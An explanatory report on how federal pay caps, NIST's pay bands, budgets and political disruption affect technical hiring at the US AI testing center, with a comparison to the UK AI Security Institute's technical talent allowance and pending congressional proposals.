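# Federal pay limits and technical hiring at the US AI Safety Institute and CAISI

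## What can the US center pay its technical staff?

The US government tests advanced AI models at a center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the Department of Commerce. The center's staff evaluate American and foreign AI systems, mainly for capabilities relevant to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They also write voluntary guidelines and arrange voluntary testing agreements with AI companies. The center opened as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, according to NIST's list of the center's news, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST (2025) announced that it would stay within the agency. In September 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella,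 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The center then took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which Reuters was using by October 12 in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The center's main task did not change, and NIST's current page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still describes it as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems.

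That work needs people whom AI companies also want. NIST (2025) asked for software engineers, AI research engineers and scientists, cyber and biosecurity experts, and computational and structural biologists in a call for expressions of interest. Officials and commentators often say that federal pay limits keep the center from hiring enough of them. The center's technical staff do face a pay ceiling of a little under $200,000, but they are on a different scale from the General Schedule, the standard federal scale for white-collar employees, which is commonly assumed to cover them. Their scale gives managers more freedom below the ceiling. The government can also lawfully pay an employee more than the ceiling in several ways.

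### The General Schedule and its ceiling

The General Schedule (GS) has 15 grades of ten steps each. A job's duties determine its grade. New employees normally start at step 1 and advance mainly by length of service, taking 18 years to reach step 10. *Adjustments of Certain Rates of Pay* (2025), an executive order by President Trump, sets base salaries for 2026 that range from $22,584 at GS-1, step 1, to $164,301 at GS-15, step 10.

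The government adds locality pay to the base salary of employees in the United States, at a percentage that varies with the local labor market. The Office of Personnel Management's *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026) lists rates from 17.06% to 46.34% across 58 areas, including 33.94% for Washington. An employee at GS-13, step 1, has a base salary of $90,925, which locality pay raises to $121,785 in Washington.

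The ceiling comes from a separate scale, the Executive Schedule, which sets the pay of cabinet secretaries and other top officials at five levels. In 2026 level I is $253,100, level II $228,000, level III $209,600, level IV $197,200 and level V $184,900. Federal law caps General Schedule salaries, including locality pay, at level IV. The cap does not affect most grades, but at the top it cancels part of the locality pay. An employee at GS-15, step 10, in Washington would earn $220,065 with full locality pay but instead earns $197,200. Washington employees at that grade reach the cap at step 6, so the last four step increases do not raise their pay.

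### NIST's own pay bands

NIST pays the center's technical staff under its own system, the Alternative Personnel Management System, which sorts jobs into career paths and divides each path into five broad bands. Scientists and engineers are on the "ZP" path. Its bands correspond to grades on the General Schedule (GS), with ZP-III covering GS-11 and 12, ZP-IV covering GS-13 and 14, and ZP-V covering GS-15.

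NIST's (2026) pay chart for the Washington area sets ZP-IV salaries at $121,785 to $187,093 for non-supervisors. Those figures are the General Schedule salaries for GS-13, step 1, and GS-14, step 10, including Washington's locality pay. Supervisors in ZP-IV can earn up to the cap of $197,200. ZP-V ranges from $169,279, the salary for GS-15, step 1, to the same cap.

NIST's pay bands differ from the General Schedule in how employees move through the salary range. A NIST manager can set a new employee's starting salary anywhere in the band, and later raises depend on performance rather than years served. NIST can start a machine learning engineer in ZP-IV in Washington at $187,093. On the General Schedule, the same engineer might start at GS-13, step 1, on $121,785, and would need a promotion and many years of step increases to reach $187,093. For a mid-career engineer, the bands are therefore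 worth up to $65,000 a year at the start. They have no advantage over the General Schedule for a senior engineer who commands more than $197,200 elsewhere.

The center's own job advertisements are consistent with this. In November 2024, NIST's *IT Specialist (AI)* (2024) offered $103,490 to $191,900 for a remote post at the US AI Safety Institute, testing AI models and attacking their safeguards. In December 2025, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* offered $120,579 to $195,200 for an AI research scientist at CAISI in Washington or San Francisco. In February 2026, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) offered $121,785 to $197,200. NIST opened all three posts to candidates at either ZP-IV or ZP-V, so each salary range runs from the bottom of the lower band to the top of the higher one.

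The top figure in each case is that year's pay cap. NIST's San Francisco pay charts list the cap as $191,900 in 2024 (NIST, 2024) and $195,200 in 2025 (NIST, 2025). The highest salary the center could advertise therefore rose by $5,300 from 2024 to 2026, to $197,200, an increase of less than 3 percent.

Experience determines a successful candidate's pay band, so the full advertised range is not open to everyone. For the February 2026 post, NIST required a year of specialized work at the GS-12 level for ZP-IV. For ZP-V, it required a year at the GS-14 level, with experience designing research methods or software systems and leading technical teams. Education did not count toward either requirement. A capable engineer who had never led a project would probably be placed in ZP-IV, where the Washington limit for non-supervisors is about $10,000 below the advertised maximum.

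The advertisements also mention direct-hire authority, which can shorten the hiring process but does not let an agency pay more. When qualified candidates are scarce, it lets the agency skip the usual ranking of applicants and the preference for military veterans. The hiring official can then consider everyone who meets the minimum qualifications. NIST used this authority for the AI Safety Institute's specialists, citing a severe shortage of candidates, and used it again in February 2026.

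### Why San Francisco pay stops at the same place

San Francisco has the highest locality percentage in the country, and several of the companies that compete for the center's candidates have their headquarters there. But the center can pay senior staff there little more than senior staff elsewhere, according to NIST's 2026 pay charts for Washington, San Francisco and places without their own locality rate.

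| Pay area | Locality pay | ZP-IV, non-supervisors | ZP-V, non-supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 46.34% | $133,060–$197,200 | $184,950–$197,200 |
| Washington | 33.94% | $121,785–$187,093 | $169,279–$197,200 |
| Rest of US | 17.06% | $106,437–$163,514 | $147,945–$192,331 |

The bottom of ZP-V is $15,671 higher in San Francisco than in Washington, but the top is the same. The band is therefore only $12,250 wide in San Francisco, compared with about $28,000 in Washington. A senior researcher who starts at the bottom of the band in San Francisco can get raises totaling only 6.6 percent before reaching the cap, unless the cap itself rises. Without the cap, full locality pay would raise the top of the San Francisco band to about $240,400.

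The cap also removes the financial reward for promotion. In San Francisco, a nonsupervisory ZP-IV employee can already reach $197,200, the maximum for ZP-V. Performance raises are the main advantage of NIST's pay system over the General Schedule, but they cannot raise the pay of employees at the cap, whom the center would find hardest to replace. The cap has little effect in the areas with the lowest locality pay, where the top ZP-V salary is $192,331 even with the full locality percentage.

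### Ways to pay above the cap

The most established exception is a separate class of senior posts. "Senior-level" posts are for experts whose work ranks above GS-15 but who do not run an organization, and "scientific and professional" posts are for high-level researchers. The Office of Personnel Management lists their 2026 salaries as $151,661 to $209,600, or up to $228,000 at agencies with a certified performance appraisal system. The higher limit is only $30,800 above the ordinary cap. Neither kind of post receives locality pay, so the limit is the same in San Francisco as in Washington. The Office of Personnel Management must allocate such posts to an agency before the agency can fill them. The advertisements from 2024 to 2026 were all for ZP-IV and ZP-V posts, and there is no public sign that the center has hired a technical expert into a senior post of either kind.

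A second option is to add a payment to the salary. Title 5 of the US Code, which governs federal employment, lets agencies offer recruitment incentives for hard-to-fill jobs and retention incentives to employees who are likely to leave. The usual maximum is 25 percent of salary for each year of service. For someone at the salary cap, that is $49,300 a year, which would bring the total to $246,500. The Office of Personnel Management can approve larger incentives, but an ordinary employee's salary, bonuses and incentives together cannot exceed Executive Schedule level I in a calendar year, and the agency must defer any excess to the next year. NIST does not mention an incentive in any of the center's job advertisements. That is weak evidence that it pays none, since agencies can agree on incentives with individual candidates and seldom publicize them.

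Critical-position pay, also under Title 5, raises the salary itself. The Office of Personnel Management, in consultation with the White House budget office, can let an agency pay up to level I ($253,100 in 2026) for a post that demands an extremely high level of expertise and is critical to an important mission. The agency has to request this and show that it could not otherwise recruit or keep the right person. The center is not publicly known to have used this authority.

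These rules probably explain why published figures for the federal ceiling differ. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, puts the ceiling at $250,000 and calls that a fraction of what private industry pays even median AI talent. That is close to level I, the limit on an ordinary employee's total pay and on the salary for a critical position. Papers that give $197,000 are referring to level IV, the limit on an ordinary employee's salary alone. Both figures are correct for what they measure. The lower one is the better guide for someone weighing an ordinary offer from the center, because the higher one requires an incentive or a special approval that NIST has not advertised.

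Congress has also given NIST its own exception, which is the most generous. Section 275 of Title 15 of the U.S. Code, as Congress amended it in August 2022, lets NIST appoint scientific, engineering and professional staff as "critical technical experts" without following the usual laws on appointment, job classification and pay. NIST can pay them up to the Vice President's official rate, which is $292,300 in 2026, or $95,100 (48 percent) above the cap. It does not need approval from the Office of Personnel Management.

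NIST may appoint no more than 15 people in this way, and the center has to share those places with the rest of the agency, whose laboratories work on subjects far from AI. The authority expires on August 9, 2027, although a Senate bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), would double the number of places and extend the deadline to the end of 2035. The section does not cover what happens to the salaries of people already in these posts after the authority expires, so a candidate would want the answer in writing.

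There is no public record of the center using this authority either. If it has not, pay law alone cannot explain every senior candidate it has lost. Fifteen people would matter a good deal to a specialized testing team, and paying all 15 the maximum instead of the ordinary cap would add about $1.4 million a year in salaries. The center would have to find that money in its budget, and NIST's leaders would have to put AI testing ahead of other uses for those positions.

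None of the exceptions would let the center pay a whole workforce private-sector salaries. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a report on bringing outside experts into government during an AI crisis, concludes that keeping hundreds of specialists on staff at competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive and probably impossible under the pay ceilings in existing law. That seems right for hundreds of people, but it may not hold for a dozen senior researchers, whom NIST has had legal authority to pay up to $292,300 each.

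The center can also get help from experts who are not on the federal payroll. CAISI planned to work with specialists as guest researchers and through nonprofit organizations, as well as by federal hiring, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. A guest researcher usually keeps a salary from a university or another employer, so the federal cap does not apply. The arrangement suits a fixed project better than a permanent job, and it requires an employer willing to keep paying the researcher.

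## What has limited hiring: pay, budget or politics?

The center probably loses some senior candidates because of the salary cap, and officials most often blame pay for its trouble in hiring. But the center's budget covers only a few dozen people even at capped salaries. By the end of September 2026, after months of political upheaval, NIST was telling applicants that none of the center's teams was hiring.

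### The case for pay

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the House science committee in July 2026 that experts in testing AI models are especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He wanted the center to attract talented people for "tours of duty" and said this would take resources. Kratsios was well placed to know, since Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited him in about April to help manage the center, Reuters later reported. Still, his testimony is an official's judgment, not data on candidates the center has lost.

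*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposal for a new government-sponsored research center, says that AI companies frequently pay new PhDs twice the cap that applies to most federal employees, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. At the 2026 cap of $197,200, that would be about $394,000 for a new PhD and at least $986,000 for a senior researcher. These multiples are plausible, but FAS does not explain how it arrived at them.

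The America First Policy Institute's brief compares the federal maximum with figures from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay. The brief puts median pay for software engineers in the AI industry at over $500,000, more than two and a half times the federal maximum. But people who choose to report their pay may not be typical.

Both comparisons probably overstate the difference in salary, because the federal cap applies to salary alone. FAS counts total compensation, which includes company stock, and the America First Policy Institute does not separate salary from equity. An engineer who leaves an AI company may well give up both salary and stock, but the value of the stock depends on how the company performs.

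Even allowing for this, the federal exceptions cannot close the gap. The $292,300 limit for critical technical experts is still about $100,000 less than FAS's figure for a new PhD, so most people who come to the center from a leading AI company will take a pay cut whatever NIST does. The effect of the higher limit on hiring depends on how many more of them would accept a cut to $292,300 than a cut to $197,200, and there is no published estimate of that.

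Many technologists seem willing to consider working for government pay. In December 2025, the Office of Personnel Management announced the U.S. Tech Force, which places cohorts of 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for one or two years. The program drew over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to the America First Policy Institute. But expressing interest doesn't commit anyone to taking a job, and Tech Force recruits technologists in general, while the center needs people who can test the most advanced AI models.

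### What the budget pays for

Congress gave the center $10 million a year for fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, FedScoop reported. The center also received a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects. Together, these gave it about $15 million in fiscal 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank.

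The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $27 million for the center. Of this, $11 million is the base budget and $16 million would pay for rapid testing of advanced systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The request is close to IFP's estimate of $26 million a year for a minimal center, which would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. IFP estimates that the center would need at least $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan.

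Congress does not appear to have provided the extra money. In early November 2026, five weeks into the new fiscal year, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still gave the center's allocation as $10 million a year. In June, the House science committee had unanimously approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the center needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the limit on the number of critical technical experts.

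By IFP's cost estimates, these sums can support few people. IFP multiplies a salary of $195,200, the cap in 2025, by 1.8 to cover benefits and overhead, which gives a total cost of about $350,000 a post. At that price, $10 million pays for at most 28 people and $15 million for 42, if the center spends nothing on computing or contractors. The center needs both, and IFP's budget for it adds 10 percent to staff costs for other overhead, then 10 percent of the total for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing. On those proportions, $10 million supports about 22 people and $15 million about 33.

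These figures may be somewhat low. IFP applies the maximum salary to everyone, including administrative staff who earn less, and its multiplier is based on costs across NIST rather than at the center. If the average salary were $150,000, each post would cost $270,000 with the same multiplier, and $15 million would pay for 55 people before any spending on computing and contracts.

NIST does not publish the center's headcount, so it is hard to tell whether the center has filled all the posts it can afford. The best available figures come from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which says the UK government's AI Security Institute has almost six times the center's funding and more than three times its staff. If that is right, the US center has a little over half as much money per employee as the UK institute. An office with plenty of money and few takers for its jobs would tend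 to have more money per employee, not less. This is modest evidence that the budget is the tighter limit, since the UK institute may spend more on computing and grants.

Higher salaries would leave the center with fewer posts unless its budget also grew. Suppose the law let the center double its salaries to about $390,000. Each post would cost $700,000 if benefits and overhead also doubled, or about $545,000 if they did not rise at all. Overhead might rise much less than salaries, because an employee paid twice as much does not need twice the office space. The table gives the number of posts, rounded down, that each budget would cover before spending on computing and contracts.

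| All-in cost per post | $10 million | $15 million | $27 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $350,000 (IFP's estimate) | 28 | 42 | 77 |
| $545,000 (salary doubles, other costs do not) | 18 | 27 | 49 |
| $700,000 (all costs double) | 14 | 21 | 38 |

On a $15 million budget, doubling everyone's salary would cut the center from 42 posts to between 21 and 27. Raising pay for only 15 critical technical experts would cost an extra $1.4 million a year, about as much as four ordinary posts. The center could afford to compete harder for a few senior researchers if it accepted a somewhat smaller staff.

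The administration could also increase the center's budget without waiting for Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that roughly 70 percent of it is flexible. Moving $12 million to the center would use less than 2 percent of that flexible money. Adding that amount to the center's fiscal 2026 total would match the $27 million request. The center's small budget therefore reflects priorities at NIST and the Commerce Department as well as decisions in Congress.

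### Political disruption

In February 2025, Axios reported that the Trump administration was targeting the US AI Safety Institute in its mass dismissals of probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with weaker job protection. Because the institute was new, most of its staff were on probation. It was unclear whether the administration objected to their work or found them the easiest people to fire. NIST has not published the number who lost their jobs. The institute survived as CAISI, and NIST was advertising technical posts there again by December. Still, the episode gave candidates a reason for caution unrelated to salary, since new hires would probably start on probation too.

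The center's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns as director in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). A Commerce official said that Fall's appointment had always been interim (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the center, and Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks. They had not done so by November 8, according to ABC News.

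In June, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of AI models, Transformer reported. That may have weakened one of the center's best ways to compete with private-sector pay. FAS says many top industry researchers have sought university posts at drastically lower salaries to gain research freedom, and it lists the ability to publish as one attraction of a government-sponsored laboratory. But the halt was either partial or temporary. NIST's list of the center's publications includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August, and a draft guide on evaluating how much AI systems improve people's performance, which is open for comment until February 2027.

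The White House then moved to take closer control. In October, Reuters cited a report by The Information that the administration planned to transfer three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked officials at the center to report informally to a White House office.

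Critics of that arrangement fear that the White House could alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think it could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. It would probably make the job less appealing to researchers who want to publish independent findings, but might make it more appealing to those who want to influence policy. The center has had little influence so far. According to Transformer, it seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government's export controls took the model offline in June, but the results had little apparent effect on the decision.

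### The hiring stop

The center has six teams, covering agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cybersecurity, frontier assessment and partnerships. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* web page, updated on September 30, 2026, lists all six as "not hiring at this time." NIST gives no reason, and it had not changed the page by November 19. The only opening the page mentions is a National Academies research associateship program in which the applied systems team takes part.

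NIST advertised for the frontier assessment team that February, and in March the center was still inviting AI experts to express interest in working there, ExecutiveGov reported. The pay cap was the same in September as in March, so it is a poor explanation for the change. A higher cap also wouldn't help candidates while every team is closed to applicants.

Money is one plausible reason for the stop. The Technology Modernization Fund loan covered the period through September 30, the last day of fiscal 2026. Unless another source replaced the loan, the center's annual funding fell from about $15 million to $10 million the next day. At IFP's all-in cost, the difference would pay for 14 posts, so a manager who expected to lose it would have good reason to stop hiring. Politics is another plausible reason, because a center with no permanent director, and with senior officials who might soon move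 to the White House, could have put off recruitment even if it had the money. The date does not show which explanation is right, because NIST may have updated the page mainly to add the center's new name, and hiring could have stopped earlier.

### Researchers who joined despite the cap

The center has recruited researchers whom AI companies would gladly hire. In 2024, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He also contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used method of training AI models on people's judgments of their answers. According to Transformer, many people think the center has some of the best technical talent in Washington.

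Christiano's case shows that federal pay does not deter every leading researcher, but he is a poor guide to what a typical candidate would do. He had already left OpenAI and founded a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, so he was used to working outside the companies that pay most. The federal pay cap may matter much more to an engineer with a San Francisco mortgage moving straight from an AI company.

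Reports conflict on whether Christiano left the center in 2026. In September he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described his work as a senior adviser at the center in the past tense. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported that he had left the center but was still a senior technical adviser in the Commerce Department. The foundation's announcement described him as a current adviser at the center who would recuse himself from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations.

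The foundation is the closest of these sources to Christiano, so he probably did keep a formal role, but the center has lost his help with its main task. There is no sign that pay was the cause. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) says he decided to join because people could soon lose control of advanced AI and overseeing OpenAI was a chance to reduce that risk. He does not discuss his salary or his reasons for changing his role at the center.

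Individual cases like his cannot show how many people the center loses to higher pay. NIST would have to publish the number of candidates who declined offers, the salaries it offered and the reasons they gave. Vacancy rates would help to separate the effect of pay from that of budget. If funded posts have stood empty for months, the center had money to hire, and low pay is a more likely cause. If every funded post is full, a higher cap might attract stronger candidates but would not increase the number of staff. Exit records would show whether employees left steadily for better-paid jobs or in clusters after events such as the dismissals of 2025 and the leadership changes of 2026. NIST has published none of these figures for the center.

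## How does the UK institute pay its staff, and could the US do the same?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to hire the same kinds of researchers as the US center and pays its most senior ones about as much as the US center can, but it has far more money to employ them. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. An allowance nearly doubles the civil service salary of its top technical staff, bringing their pay to £145,000, close to the US cap of $197,200. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to pay US experts more, but most would cover only a few people or provide little money to hire them.

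### The technical talent allowance

AISI pays technical employees a salary in two parts. The first is the civil service base salary for the employee's level, which AISI assigns according to the scope of the job and the employee's experience. The second is a "technical talent allowance" worth between 63 and 101 percent of the base. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a call for researchers to work on controlling future AI agents and investigating their misbehavior, lists five levels.

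| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total | Total at $1.36 to the pound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | $88,400–$102,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | $115,600–$129,200 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | $142,800–$156,400 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | $170,000–$183,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | $197,200 |

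A level 7 researcher has a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395, for a total of £145,000. AISI also pays 28.97 percent of the base into the researcher's pension, or £21,613 a year. If the same rate applied to the full £145,000, the contribution would be £42,007. The allowance therefore costs the government less than an equal rise in base salary would, and is worth less to the employee. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base, so a promotion from level 6 to level 7 does not raise the employer's pension contribution.

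The allowance is part of the regular paycheck, and employees can spend it as they like, according to AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

The civil service has a separate pay framework for digital, data and technology staff, but AISI places these posts outside it because, it says, the work demands deep expertise in the safety and design of the most advanced AI systems. The £145,000 maximum also seems less rigid than the US cap, since AISI says only that "most offers" fall within the published range.

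The allowance lets AISI pay specialists well without making them managers. In June 2026, AISI advertised for a new director, one of its two leaders, at a salary of £100,000 to £162,500. A level 7 researcher can earn £45,000 more than the bottom of that range.

### Exceptions to normal hiring rules

UK departments must normally fill civil service jobs through fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates these appointments, can make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. AISI asked for help in 2024, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The people AISI wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. AISI's department argued that it had to build the team quickly and could not find the necessary skills elsewhere in government.

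The Commission responded with a pilot of "Class Approvals." AISI could hire a small number of people without open competition if the jobs and the selection process met certain conditions, which included technical and behavioral interviews. The Commission monitored how AISI used the approvals and allowed more as AISI's reporting improved. It has since extended the approach to other organizations. To keep the system transparent, the Commission publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts.

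These exceptions affect how quickly AISI can hire but not what it can pay, much like direct-hire authority in the US. The Commission describes them as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period, so they may not lead to permanent jobs. It does not report how long AISI now takes to hire someone. AISI's usual process for technical jobs still includes a written application, one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, so few candidates are likely to start within a week.

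### Where the UK's advantage lies

The UK institute does not clearly pay more than the US center in absolute terms. Its level 7 salary equals the US cap when the pound is worth $1.36. That salary is worth $188,500 at $1.30 and $203,000 at $1.40, so the two stay within 5 percent of each other across that range. At lower levels, the US center may well pay more. Its ZP-IV band for non-supervisors in Washington starts at $121,785, which is above the UK institute's entire level 3 range and about the lower half of its level 4 range, though the grades do not match exactly.

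The UK institute was recruiting well when its top salaries were lower than the US institute's. A 2024 Reuters article carried by Fox News put the highest pay for posts such as head of engineering at $170,829, and for a job overseeing work on AI's effects on society at £47,000. In November 2024, the US institute advertised up to $191,900. Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, told Reuters that it had recruited experts from companies including Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

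Relative pay is a more plausible advantage. A level 7 researcher at the UK institute earns 1.94 times the base salary for that level, while ordinary technical staff at NIST have the same pay cap as General Schedule employees in any other field. AISI's salaries probably also compare better with the local market, because AI companies generally pay less in London than in San Francisco. Hogarth said that AISI compares its salaries with those in industry, but he gave no figures, so the size of this advantage is hard to judge.

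The UK and US institutes differ most in how much money they have for staff. AISI has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to its advertisement for a director. Transformer puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times the US center's, counting the center's appropriation and half of its loan, which implies a UK budget of a little under $90 million. Without the loan, the same budget is almost nine times the center's, so published ratios can differ widely even when they use the same figure for UK spending.

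A budget of $90 million would pay for nearly 200 people at the US center, based on the Institute for Progress's estimates of salaries, overhead, contracts and computing. AISI has about as many staff. The match is partly a coincidence, since AISI pays many employees less than the US cap and may spend more on research grants. Its Alignment Project, for example, has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 outside teams. Still, the calculation suggests that the US could build an institute of similar size under its existing pay cap with similar funding. It is less certain that the US could fill those posts with equally good people.

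### Pay is still a problem in the UK

Even with the allowance, AISI's salaries are lower than those at AI companies. A salary of £145,000 is only about half of what the Federation of American Scientists estimates new PhDs frequently earn there in the US. Hogarth said in 2024 that AISI's technical experts wanted more from the job than a high salary, and that they came to help make AI models safe.

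In 2026 AISI advertised for someone to lead work on pay, including the technical allowance and staff retention. It described this work as a top priority for its director and chief technical officer, and asked for help developing "non-standard reward approaches." The priority given to pay suggests that the allowance had not solved the problem. AISI also lists a former chief scientist and a former research director on its careers page, but does not explain there why either left.

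### What Congress could change

The US could already pay more than the UK's top salary by adding the usual maximum incentive to a salary at the cap, unless the pound rose above $1.70. But an allowance as large as the UK's, which is worth 94 percent of base salary at level 7, would require a change in US law because Congress has capped both salary and total pay. Members of Congress have instead proposed letting more experts earn up to the Vice President's rate of $292,300.

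| Law or proposal | Who could be paid up to that rate | When the power would end |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | 15 people across NIST | August 2027 |
| Senate bill, S. 3952 | 30 people across NIST | December 2035 |
| House bill, H.R. 9363 | 15 people at the center | Five years after enactment |
| Great American AI Act draft | Any number at the center or NIST | Three years after enactment at the center; no end date at NIST |

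The U.S. Senate bill, which went to the Commerce Committee in February 2026, would make the smallest change, because the center would still share the places with the rest of NIST.

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), which the House science committee approved in June, would give the center 15 expert positions of its own. PRIA's *AI Security and Innovation Act*, a summary by a bill-tracking service, says that these experts could receive "high executive pay rates." The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) caps their pay at the Vice President's rate. The center would also have to report to Congress each year on gaps in its staff and recommend ways to recruit and keep people. These reports could provide some of the hiring data that NIST does not publish.

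The main weakness of H.R. 9363, which has not become law, is its limited funding. Fifteen experts at the maximum salary would cost about $7.9 million a year with benefits and overhead, or 40 percent of the $20 million the bill authorizes. Transformer reports that a House procedural rule prevented lawmakers from authorizing more. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Transformer that the bill would let the center do roughly what it does now, but a little better.

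A House discussion draft from June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, comes closest to solving both problems. It sets no limit on the number of highly paid experts and authorizes $100 million a year for three years. That would pay about 190 people at the maximum salary if none of it went to computing or contracts. The center could also charge fees to large AI developers and their auditors, and spend the money without waiting for an appropriation. The fees would give it a steadier income, but some of its money would come from companies whose models it tests.

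The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft from Rep. Trahan's office says the center could pay experts "above the GS scale." That is correct, but their salaries still could not exceed the Vice President's. The center's pay authority would also end after three years, along with the section of law establishing the center. NIST's pay authority would become permanent, but it might not cover the center's employees because the draft would move the center out of NIST.

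The draft's sponsors, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had not introduced it when Transformer reported on it. According to Transformer, a provision overriding state AI laws was too broad for most Democrats and nearly ended the draft's chances in this Congress.

Obernolte and Trahan included no special pay authority in their next major bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The version they introduced in July would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules for AI developers and license their auditors, but it authorizes no annual funding for that official's office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes this gap and points out that the bill never mentions CAISI. The new office would probably have to recruit under ordinary federal pay rules, and might compete with CAISI for the same people. LegiScan's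 *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

A bipartisan group of House members announced another plan on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The plan is an outline rather than a bill, so any power to pay experts more would depend on later legislative text.

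### Ways around the federal pay scale

Congress could give the center a "highly qualified experts" authority, which would let it appoint outside specialists without the usual hiring process. The Defense Department already has such an authority for temporary appointments. The effect on pay would depend on the limit Congress sets. The draft Great American AI Act, for example, would let the Labor Department appoint up to 20 such experts in AI, but only at GS-15 pay. A similar provision for the center would speed up hiring without raising the pay cap.

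A nonprofit NIST foundation could raise private money and pay researchers to work alongside the center. Federal law generally bars outsiders from supplementing a federal employee's salary for government work, so the foundation would have to employ the researchers or fund fellowships. This is still a proposal for the center, and it would create a conflict of interest because AI companies and their investors would be among the most likely donors.

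A contractor-run national laboratory would be a larger change. Private contractors and universities operate most of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and the scientists there work for the operator, so the federal pay cap does not apply to them. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a new government-sponsored AI laboratory partly for this reason. Transformer says some lawmakers have considered moving the center to the Energy Department, but the cap would still apply if its staff remained federal employees.

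Such a laboratory would take time to set up, and the government would still have to fund it. Its staff could run tests and publish research, but federal officials would have to make the government's decisions. The Senate bill would reinforce this limit by requiring contractors and fellows who do AI work under it to certify that they will not perform "inherently governmental functions." So the center would still need enough experts on the federal payroll to choose the tests and judge the results.

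## What does a technical person gain and give up by joining?

An engineer who leaves a leading AI company for the US center will probably lose more in company stock than in salary. The job is also temporary and may offer little security in the first year. In return, staff can test AI models before their release and advise the government on them, though the center's influence has been modest. People with no stake in an AI company give up much less, and some of them can work at the center while a university or nonprofit keeps paying them.

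### Conditions of employment

CAISI employees must be US citizens and work in person in Washington or San Francisco, according to NIST's careers page. The location requirement is stricter than in November 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute advertised a remote post. Working hours are flexible, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

NIST set the same terms in its advertisements for the frontier assessment and agent security teams. It can extend the appointments up to four years without making employees compete for their jobs again. Employees must pass a drug test and may be tested at random later. They must also file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after that, so that ethics officials can check for conflicts of interest.

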